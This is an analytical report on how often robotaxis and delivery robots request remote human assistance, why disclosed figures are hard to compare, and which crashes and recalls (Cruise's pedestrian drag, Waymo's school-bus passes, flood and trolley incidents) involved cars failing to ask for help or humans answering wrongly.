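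404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* describes a Serve robot in Chicago that drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter. Cameras and laser scanners have difficulty detecting glass because they mostly detect what lies behind it. The software may have classified the path as clear until the impact, in which case nothing would have triggered a request for help beforehand.

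A homeowner in East Hollywood told the television station KTLA that a Coco robot crashed into the garden at the end of February 2026, uprooted plants and drove off with part of the fence caught in its wheel (Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries*). Coco had launched its new autonomous model that week, but its older robots relied on remote pilots, and the report does not identify which kind crashed. An autonomous robot should have treated the drag on its wheel as a reason to stop and call a human. If a pilot was driving, the robot left with the fence even though a human was already connected.

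## How often do robotaxis ask for help?

Robotaxi companies disclose about as little as Starship and Serve do about how often their vehicles ask for help. Cruise disclosed a rate in 2023, after a newspaper had published one. Waymo has released enough about its staffing to calculate a maximum rate, and a count of its longer stops in California is now public. These figures measure different things, so comparing them takes care.

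### Cruise's figures from 2023

In early November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened to help its driverless cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. It cited two people familiar with the company's operations and also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise had grounded its fleet after a serious collision the month before.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the technology forum Hacker News that remote assistants were helping the cars 2 to 4% of the time on average, in complex urban environments. According to Teslarati, he added that the newspaper's figure counted the sessions that cars had started, many of which the car resolved before a human looked at them.

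A Cruise spokesperson told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, the spokesperson said, and the cars often started a session before they were certain they would need help, for example when roadworks blocked the intended path.

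| Figure | What it counted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2.5 to 5 miles | Sessions started by the cars, according to Vogt | How many a human answered |
| Every 4 to 5 miles | Sessions, including precautionary ones | How many changed what the car did |
| 2 to 4% of the time | Time with a session in progress | How many sessions there were |
| One assistant per 15 to 20 cars | Remote assistants only | How busy they were |
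| 1.5 workers per car | The whole operations staff | How many of them gave remote assistance |

Cruise's figures are reasonably consistent with each other. If its cars averaged 10 mph in city traffic, they would take 24 to 30 minutes to cover the four to five miles between sessions, and 2 to 4% of that time is 29 to 72 seconds per session. An assistant responsible for 15 to 20 cars would be in a session for 30 to 80% of a shift, which is a busy but feasible workload.

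The two staffing ratios are also compatible. At 1.5 workers per car, a group of 15 to 20 cars would have 22 to 30 workers, one of whom would be a remote assistant on duty. The newspaper's ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much help the cars needed on the road.

Vogt also wrote that Cruise's cars already received remote assistance so little of the time that reducing it further would save little money, especially since human review was useful in some situations. If he was right, Cruise's rate partly reflected the low cost of asking, and the cars could perhaps have managed with fewer requests.

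### What the companies told the Senate

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles start remote assistance sessions, for example per mile or per trip. He also asked what share of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. None of the companies gave either number.

| Company | Answer on frequency |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Trade secret, and the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers |
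| May Mobility | Confidential, constantly changing and not comparable between companies |
| Aurora (trucks) | The frequency "varies" |
| Nuro | Details could compromise security, privacy or confidential information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question, with a general reference to trade secrets |
| Motional | Only the share of requests that concern static obstacles |
| Zoox | No figure and no specific reason |

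Waymo argues in its letter that the number would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. The company has the number, because it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. A rival could probably learn something from that breakdown. It is harder to see what a rival would gain from a single national average, and Cruise released one without claiming it was secret.

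May Mobility's objection is better. One company might count a check for litter on the back seat as a session, while another might count only requests about the road. A company whose cars request help early, as a precaution, would also look worse than one whose cars request it late. But this is a reason to agree on a definition, after which the companies could publish comparable figures.

Waymo also makes a fair point that the car resolves some requests by itself, so the raw number of requests is not a good measure. But Markey's second question was about sessions that change the driving plan, which would have excluded those requests.

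Markey's office argues that if the cars often need human help, they still depend heavily on people, which undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. Since the companies make bold safety claims, the office thinks the public should know how often the cars rely on human guidance. It considers Tesla's silence especially concerning because Tesla's operators can also drive the cars.

The office also sent follow-up questions. The answers included worst-case latencies that the letters had left out, 500 milliseconds for May Mobility and 333 milliseconds for Zoox, but still no request rates.

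The case for disclosure is strong, but requiring companies to publish only a request rate would give them a reason to make their cars request help less often, which could make the cars less safe.

### How often could Waymo's staff answer?

Waymo's staffing puts a limit on how many requests people can answer. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, and its cars drove more than four million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so the assistant time available for each mile was at most

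(70 × 168 × 3,600) / 4,000,000 = 10.6 seconds

Waymo has not published how long an assistant spends on a request. If the average were 30 seconds, the team could answer at most one request every 2.8 miles, even with every assistant working nonstop. In practice, assistants need some idle time, or a queue would form whenever several cars requested help at once.

More generally, if an answer takes h seconds and assistants spend a share u of their time answering, the average distance between answered requests is

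h / (10.6 × u) miles

| Time per answered request | Always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 1.9 miles | 3.8 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 5.7 miles | 11.3 miles |
| 60 seconds | 5.7 miles | 11.3 miles | 22.7 miles |

The true rate is probably well below the maximum for any given handling time. The 70 assistants include the Event Response Team, whose members also deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. That work takes time away from ordinary requests.

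Waymo's staffing figures don't show that its cars need much less help than Cruise's did. Waymo had 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, but that count is its whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, while Cruise's ratio may count only cars on the road. At 30 seconds per answer, Waymo's team could also handle Cruise's rate of one session every four to five miles.

The limit applies only to requests that a human answers. Requests that the car resolves before an agent opens them take up no staff time, so the cars could send any number of them. Waymo's "vast majority" could mean that the cars resolve 80% of requests without an answer, or 95%. Suppose agents answer one request every 5.7 miles. At 80%, agents answer one in five requests, so the cars send one every 1.1 miles. At 95%, the cars send one about every 0.3 miles.

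The fleet has grown since February. By August, Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars and about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to The Star, up from 400,000. If mileage grew at the same rate as trips and the number of assistants stayed the same, the available time would have fallen to 8.5 seconds per mile. But Waymo told Markey that it would adjust its staffing as the request rate changed, and there seems to be no public count of its assistants newer than the one used in the February calculation.

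### Waymo's longer stops in California

Waymo's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission give a different count. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 "remote assistance stops" over 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is one every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides.

Hubbard describes these as stops where the remote team helps a car. They are probably the commission's "stoppage events", which must last at least two minutes. Most answered requests take only seconds, so this count would exclude them.

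A rough calculation supports this. If Waymo's whole fleet, which drove four million miles a week, had made stops at California's rate in February, it would have made about 19,600 a week. Each assistant on duty would have handled 1.7 an hour, which would have taken only 14% of their time even at five minutes per stop. Unless the assistants were idle for most of their shifts, they must have spent much of their time on requests that don't appear in the state's count.

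Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, remote assistants therefore probably answer between one request every 206 miles and one every 2.8 miles. The highest rate is about 70 times the lowest, so outsiders can learn little about the actual rate from the published numbers.

California averaged about 1,760 of these stops a day in the third quarter, more than the 1,593 stoppage events in San Francisco's blackout area over 11 hours in December 2025. The daily figure covers the whole state and a fleet that had grown since the blackout, so ordinary days were not as bad. A count of stops is a poor guide to disruption without their length and location, because a car that waits two minutes on an empty side street counts the same as one that blocks an ambulance for 40.

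The trend in stops also depends on whether they are counted per mile or per ride. From the second quarter to the third, Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%, because the cars drove many more miles without passengers. Stops per mile stayed flat, so stops per 100 rides must have risen from about 3.3 to 4.0. Hubbard concludes that remote help scales with miles driven, not rides.

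Two quarters are not much evidence for this. The mix of driving also changed, because Waymo began returning to freeways at the end of July. Freeways have no junctions and few double-parked vans, so driving on them may produce fewer stops. If so, the rate on city streets could have risen while the overall rate stayed the same.

### What a falling rate can mean

Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile over time, and that it expected this to continue. A lower rate can mean that the car handles more situations correctly by itself. It can also mean that engineers have raised the level of doubt at which the car asks for help, so it now acts alone in situations where it used to ask.

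The next table compares these two explanations using invented numbers. In both, the rate of requests falls by 60%. A needed request is one where the car would have made a mistake without help.

| Per 100,000 miles | Before | Better driving | Less willing to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations where the car needs help | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Needed requests | 90 | 36 | 60 |
| Unneeded requests | 410 | 164 | 140 |
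| Total requests | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Missed requests | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Share of requests that were needed | 18% | 18% | 30% |

A company that published only its total could report the same progress in both cases, even though missed requests fell to 4 in one and rose to 40 in the other. The share of requests that were needed can also mislead, because on that measure alone the car that is less willing to ask looks more efficient. Its share is higher because it has stopped sending many of its doubtful requests.

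The request rate needs to be paired with an estimate of how often the car should have asked for help but didn't. To get one, a company could have people review a random sample of driving in which the car didn't ask, without telling them what the car did next. The reviewers would record what they would have advised, and the company would count the cases where the car made a mistake that this advice would have prevented.

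Random sampling would be slow, since 10,000 miles would contain only about four missed requests even in the worse case. Reviewing more of the driving near roadworks, school buses and emergency vehicles would find more, but the company would then need to correct for oversampling those places.

A company that can't review enough driving can also use other records. If the car is driving better, moving violations, long stops, complaints from emergency crews and collisions should all become less frequent. If requests for help fall while some of these rise, the car may have become too reluctant to ask. A change in the mix of roads can also distort this comparison, so it should cover the same roads and similar traffic in both periods.

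Some requests can also disappear for reasons that neither explanation covers. For example, Waymo's blackout marker reduces confirmation checks at traffic lights that have lost power. If a company reported its requests by type, such a change would be easy to recognise.

Hubbard reports that Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters published in this format. Complaints rose over the same period. The rate of long stops did not change, so the drop in collisions suggests that the cars were not simply taking more risks to avoid asking for help. But collision counts miss some cases where a car should have asked, since Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents that led to its November recall.

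Recalls are less useful for this purpose. Waymo issued three for software problems between December and August, as many as in the previous 22 months, according to The Star. Its fleet had more than quintupled since early 2025, so more frequent recalls don't necessarily mean more errors per mile. A Waymo spokesperson told the newspaper that the rate of "edge cases" (unusual situations that cause trouble) was falling as the company expanded. No one can compare that rate with the number of requests for help until Waymo publishes how it counts edge cases.

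### What companies have to report

As of December 2026, no California or federal rule seems to require companies to publish how many requests for help their vehicles send. Existing rules mostly cover events in which something has visibly gone wrong.

The CPUC's stoppage data are reported under its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Before that decision, companies carrying passengers in California did not have to submit detailed information about cars that stopped when they should have been moving. The decision also extended the full reporting requirements to pilot programmes with more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had opposed wider reporting by pilot programmes, calling it a burden, particularly for companies not yet running a commercial service.

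Waymo was still claiming confidentiality for its quarterly stoppage data in January 2026, but the totals Hubbard uses have since become public through Robotaxi Tracker, a site that compiles the commission's data. The totals are enough to calculate a rate per mile, but they don't show how long assistants took to answer.

The rules that California DMV adopted in April 2026 require data on immobilisations, system failures, hard braking and miles driven. They also let police issue a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation. These notices could reveal some cases where a car should have asked for help but didn't, such as when it illegally passes a school bus, but only if an officer sees the violation.

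Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA. Zoox told Markey that its reports would include whether its remote assistants played any role in a reportable event. Waymo and Zoox let the agency publish their crash descriptions, but Waymo notes that some other companies ask it to keep theirs confidential. A crash report may therefore show that a request for help came before a collision, but not how often similar requests ended safely.

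| Event | California's utilities commission | California DMV | NHTSA crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car resolves its own request while moving | No | No | No |
| A human answers within seconds and the car drives on | No | No | No |
| The car stops for over two minutes and needs help | Yes | Yes, if it is stuck in an active traffic lane | No |
| A reportable crash follows a request | Yes, as a collision | Yes, as a collision | Yes, possibly with the assistant's role |
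| The car makes an illegal manoeuvre without asking | Only if there is a citation, complaint or collision | If police issue a notice | Only if there is a reportable crash |

NHTSA came closest to collecting a request rate through an exemption that required Zoox to report unplanned inputs from remote assistants every month. The reports would have left out requests that the car resolved by itself, and the exemption ran only until August 2026.

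The commission argued for collecting more detail on incidents because citations and complaints may reveal a problem before a more serious incident occurs. The same argument applies to requests for help, since a sudden rise at one junction or a sudden fall just after a software update could also be an early sign of a problem.

No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to Markey's office. The Star reports that NHTSA has started developing safety standards for driverless cars. If those standards set a common definition of a request and required companies to count cabin checks separately from questions about the road, May Mobility could no longer object that the figures are not comparable.

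## Which failures did robotaxis not recognise as a reason to ask?

A count of requests leaves out cases in which a car needed help but did not request it. Recall reports and crash investigations describe some of these cases. Sometimes the software did not detect the problem, and sometimes it detected the problem but gave another goal more weight. In a Cruise crash in October 2023, the software misinterpreted a collision that had just happened.

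| Cause | Cases | What is public about a request |
|---|---|---|
| The software missed the problem | Waymo cars that drove past closure signs on freeway ramps | The recall report mentions none |
| It gave another goal more weight | Waymo cars that moved off beside stopped school buses, and probably the one that drove on into flood water | The recall reports mention none |
| It misread what had just happened | The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian | The car contacted remote staff but did not wait for them |
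| Not known | The Waymo cars on the San Diego trolley tracks and at the police road block | Public accounts mention none |

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

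At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph.

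The ADS had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, it checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, but not whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. A remote assistant could hardly have helped at this stage, because even a request sent as the Nissan struck her would have left less than three seconds for an answer.

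Exponent concluded that the second collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical, citing Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have prevented it. The car sent its first braking command half a second after that.

The car's next action depended on how its software classified the impact. The collision detection system used the positions of nearby objects just before the impact to work out which part of the car had made contact. By then, the laser scanners detected almost nothing of the pedestrian except one raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and recorded a side impact.

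A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose the milder response of pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

| Seconds after the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
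| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds makes the car begin to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

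Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona also received a three-second video of the collision within seconds. According to a Cruise employee's notes from interviews about a week later, one remote assistant saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two assistants only after mass redundancies at Cruise in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

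The car therefore contacted remote assistance too late for the answer to affect whether it moved. The software had registered a collision with a presumed vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, but the car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman thinks it should have stayed where it was until remote assistants had assessed the scene. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been anxious to clear the lane after so much criticism of stalled cars.

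Under the rule for asking, (p − q)L > c, this is an easy case. Waiting ten seconds does very little harm, while moving a car with somebody beneath it can cause terrible injuries. The main doubt is over q, the chance that the human is wrong too. Preparing to brief NHTSA the next morning, a Cruise director planned to say that remote assistance had called the crash a "minor collision", for which a pull-over was permissible. That label can't have prompted the manoeuvre, because the car moved before anyone connected. But if the car had asked and the staff had given it the same label, waiting for them would not have helped.

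A car can stay still after such a collision without anyone having to work out what happened. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, it told NHTSA that a car with the new software would have remained stationary in the October crash.

Both reports have limits as evidence. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the most favourable picture possible. The misclassified impact reflects poorly on Cruise, though, which makes that part easier to believe.

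### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back in. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to such a bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

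NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The ADS has features that keep it from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, the ADS could wrongly classify a car yielding to a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road.

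| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software |
| Mid-September | The software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case |
| 25 September to 14 November | Police issue 12 citations |
| October | Engineers find the fault while analysing a rise in illegal passes |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected vehicles receive it |
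| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and Waymo reported no collisions. Waymo's first known case happened on the same date as the Atlanta case, but Waymo says the car slowed to 5 mph and then continued, while NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped. They may have been two different cars.

The report does not mention remote assistance, so it is unclear whether any of these cars requested it. The fault was unlikely to prompt a request, because the software had detected the bus and had clear, though wrong, grounds for driving on, which left no uncertainty to measure.

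A rule could have caught the error by making the car request help whenever it was about to move while the school bus's stop arm was still out. Fairfield and colleagues' patent includes school buses among its possible triggers, but requesting help at every school bus would produce many unneeded requests. Correctly working software should almost never try to move while the arm is out, so this rule would add very few requests. It would still need a reliable human to answer, since in January 2026 another Waymo car requested help with a school bus and received the wrong answer.

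Waymo changed the priorities instead. With the new software, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over staying put for a school bus.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely drive through. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable but only slowed down and kept going, although deep water can make a car lose control. Waymo found that its cars could do this on faster roads and recalled 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

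In this case the software did detect a possible problem, because it classified the water as "potentially untraversable". The recall report doesn't explain why the vehicle continued, and it doesn't mention a request for remote assistance. Stopping on a fast road is dangerous, so the planner may have reduced speed to balance the risk from the water against the risk of a crash from behind. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle but of little use if the water is deep.

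An example with invented numbers shows how little doubt should be enough here. Suppose that driving on slowly costs 1 if the water is shallow and 500 if it is too deep, while stopping to ask costs 10 either way, including the danger from traffic behind. If d is the chance that the water is too deep, driving on has an expected cost of 1 + 499d. Asking is better whenever

d > 9/499, or about 1.8%

So a car that estimated a 95% chance of getting through the water should still have stopped and asked for remote assistance, but software that acts only on the more likely description of the water would have driven on.

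Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall four days after the incident. The company's tighter weather limits and map changes were only an interim remedy, and NHTSA told it in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Keeping cars away from likely floods reduces how often they face this decision, but it doesn't help a car that meets water nobody predicted.

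### Poles, gates and chains

Two earlier Waymo recalls involved objects that people would easily see. In May 2024, an empty car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles the following month. The software had given the pole a low score for the damage a collision would cause, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley.

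Damage scores let a car drive over a plastic bag or through a few leaves without braking. When a score is wrong, the planner still treats it as certain, so nothing triggers a request for help identifying the object. The fix raised the scores for poles and similar objects and improved the mapping of road edges.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, a problem it had already addressed in a software update the previous year. A chain is thin and may hang across a gap that looks open, so the software could have either missed these barriers or underrated them. There seems to be no public account of a vehicle asking for remote assistance before any of the collisions in the two recalls.

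### The trolley tracks in San Diego

On 17 November 2026, the day California's freeway ban became public, a driverless Waymo car got stuck on the tracks at a trolley crossing in downtown San Diego. The gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. The car reversed through a gate arm to get off the tracks, damaging the arm, but no train is reported to have hit the car, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The Machine Record bases its account on three press reports and links to no documents from a regulator. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials want more say over driverless vehicles after the ban and the incident.

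Reversing through the gate was probably right. Human drivers who get trapped on a crossing should do the same, because a broken gate arm matters far less than a collision with a train. The mistake seems to have been driving onto the tracks in the first place. If traffic ahead was at a standstill, the car should have waited before the crossing until there was room on the other side, and asked for remote assistance while it waited if it was unsure whether there was room.

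The register does not record why the car stopped on the tracks or whether it requested assistance. It is therefore unclear whether the car reversed on its own or at a remote assistant's suggestion.

### The limits of a trigger based on doubt

Under the rule for asking, a car requests help when p, its chance of being wrong, exceeds a threshold. The car has to use its own software's estimate of p, which can be far too low. If the car in Atlanta had p close to 1 but an estimate close to 0, it would have driven on under this rule. Lowering the threshold does almost nothing for such errors, though it helps when the estimate is higher.

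Confident errors arise in two ways, which call for different remedies. Some occur even when a car accurately estimates its chance of being wrong. If a fleet makes ten million decisions and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, about ten will be wrong. To catch those ten by asking, the cars would have to request help with all ten million decisions.

Other failures are systematic, meaning the software keeps making the same mistake in a certain kind of scene. If it estimates a one-in-a-million chance of error at each stopped school bus, but the true chance is one in 20, it would make about 50 errors over 1,000 buses when its estimates implied almost none. The school bus fault was probably systematic, since it appeared with one software release and went away with another. The errors at the freeway closures that cars entered in groups were presumably systematic too.

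A fixed trigger does not need an accurate estimate, but the software still has to detect the event that sets it off. The software registered a collision in the Cruise crash, a stopped bus in the school bus cases and possibly impassable water in the flood, so a fixed rule could have made the car wait for a human each time. Such a rule would not have worked at the Phoenix ramps, because the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

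### Remedies

**An independent monitor** is a second system that checks the main software and can stop the car or request remote assistance. It is useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the main software's. Suppose 30% of the main software's errors have a cause that makes both systems fail, such as a lane edge missing from a shared map. A monitor that would catch 90% of errors if the two failed independently then catches 90% of the remaining 70%, or 63% overall.

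A check on the Cruise car's wheel speeds, meant to find mechanical faults, happened to act as something like an independent monitor. It had no information about pedestrians, but it stopped the dragging after 20 feet, when the pull-over could have continued for up to 100. It worked because it measured the car's movement and did not rely on the software's interpretation of the collision. But it was slow, taking about four seconds from the start of the pull-over to trigger a stop and three more to complete it. A purpose-built monitor could have compared the side camera's images with the assumption that nobody was under the car.

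Monitors that flag unusual scenes raise many false alarms, as the tests of vision-language models showed. Monitoring for specific forbidden actions, such as passing a school bus with its stop arm extended, should produce far fewer.

People who review driving in which the car didn't ask for help have to choose the right scenes. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, during which Waymo's cars drove roughly 14 million miles. A random 1% of that driving would probably have included none of the 12 incidents. A review of every encounter with a stopped school bus would have included all of them, as long as the software had labelled the buses correctly. Because the review happens after the drive, it can lead to better software but can't prevent the mistakes it finds.

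**Fleet-wide pattern detection** means looking for a change in how often something happens. Waymo found the school bus fault this way when its engineers analysed a rising number of illegal passes. It took 38 days from the first known case to order the fix and 56 days from that case to finish installing it. The last citation came during the installation.

The statistics alone would have allowed a faster response. Suppose a fleet normally passes one school bus illegally each week, and a new release raises this to four. If nothing had changed, the chance of four or more cases in a week would be about 2%, and the chance of eight or more in two weeks would be 0.1%. A company that counted these events automatically could therefore be almost certain within two weeks that something was wrong. It could then go back to the previous release while engineers looked for the cause, provided the older software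 was safe in other respects.

Pattern detection suits systematic errors, but the company needs a way to count them that doesn't depend on whether the software registered uncertainty. A car can log that it passed a stop arm it had detected, but if it misses a closure sign, its log shows nothing unusual. The company then has to compare the car's routes with the road agency's list of closures, or wait for the police to call.

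The best time to find such a fault is before release. Engineers could run the old and new software on the same recorded school bus encounters and have people review only the cases where the decisions differ. Waymo's report does not explain why the company's tests missed the fault. One possible reason is that a recording can't show how the bus driver would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

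### Do low crash rates answer the concern?

Companies can reply that such misses are rare. Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar roads. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. If the cars are already safer than human drivers, extra checks might do more harm than good by making the cars stop in traffic more often.

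This is a good argument against making cars ask about everything. Every request takes time, and a person who takes a human-driven taxi because the robotaxis are too slow may be worse off. But crash rates are weak evidence about missed requests, for several reasons.

Many misses cause no harm only because nobody is in the way. None of the 12 cited school bus incidents involved a collision, but even if one illegal pass in five led to a collision, there would be a 7% chance of seeing none in 12. A low crash rate is also an average over many roads and software versions. Waymo's ADS passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the faulty release that drove past school buses came out the following month, so none of those 100 million miles were driven with it.

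Rare events also become frequent in a large fleet. The citations averaged only about one per 1.2 million miles, but the fleet drove two million miles a week, which meant nearly two citations a week.

Cruise's managers gave the same reply the day after the crash. Engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until its cars could better detect pedestrians underneath them or outside the area right next to them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record.

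The crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, but that record was too short to show that the problem was as rare as Vogt thought. One event in five million miles is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about one per million. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which was driving four million miles a week by February 2026, would be involved in about four such injuries a week.

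Waymo's much longer record supports the claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers, but that doesn't justify accepting a known type of error that the software makes with high confidence. Requiring a human's approval before a car passes an extended stop arm, or keeping the car still after it may have hit a person, would add very few requests and would not depend on the software detecting its own mistake.

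## What happens when the human gives the wrong answer?

Human approval before a car passes a school bus's extended stop arm helps only if the human answers correctly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a confirmation check to a remote assistant. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up students.

### The Austin case

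The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, released a preliminary account in March, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was coming the other way in the left eastbound lane. The NTSB describes these events:

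1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The stationary Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the right eastbound lane.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

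Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives no reason for the question, but this explanation is plausible. When other drivers overtake, it is normally good evidence that a car can go too, but here it was misleading because those drivers were breaking the law. The assistant may have made the same inference from the video.

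The first three cars also drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly blocked the Waymo car's cameras from seeing the stop arms. The NTSB does not describe what the assistant saw, how long the answer took, or whether the screen offered any choice besides yes and no.

School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far because the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. The article reports that Waymo is testing with the school district's buses to better understand their lighting patterns. A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a still image or jerky video could show it as off, but that would not explain how the assistant missed the stop arms.

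### Incidents before and after

The Austin school district had counted 24 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB added another, on 25 March, to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). Neither the NTSB's account of the January incident nor Talk1370's account of the March one mentions remote assistance, so they may have had a different cause. School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers commit the vast majority of the district's thousands of stop-arm violations.

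In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing its software remedy in November 2025. According to NHTSA's recall report, that remedy dealt with cars that moved off by themselves to avoid obstructing another vehicle. It could not have corrected a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan. The agency will examine both the remedy and the causes of the later incidents.

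Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Why the car did not reject the answer

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office doubts this because of the Austin case. As with traffic lights, the assurance means less when the human supplies a fact than when the human suggests a path. In Austin, the car asked for a fact that its software had not settled, so the answer "No" did not conflict with anything the software had already determined. The lane ahead was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

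The table applies this distinction to several requests. The last two are among the tasks that Koopman lists for remote assistants.

| Question for the human | What the car can check itself | Likely result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which way round the parked van? | Whether the path is clear | The car rejects the path or stops |
| Is this traffic light green? | Whether cross traffic is coming | The car enters on red and may have to brake |
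| Is this a school bus with active signals? | Whether anyone is in its path now | The car passes the bus, and a child may step out |
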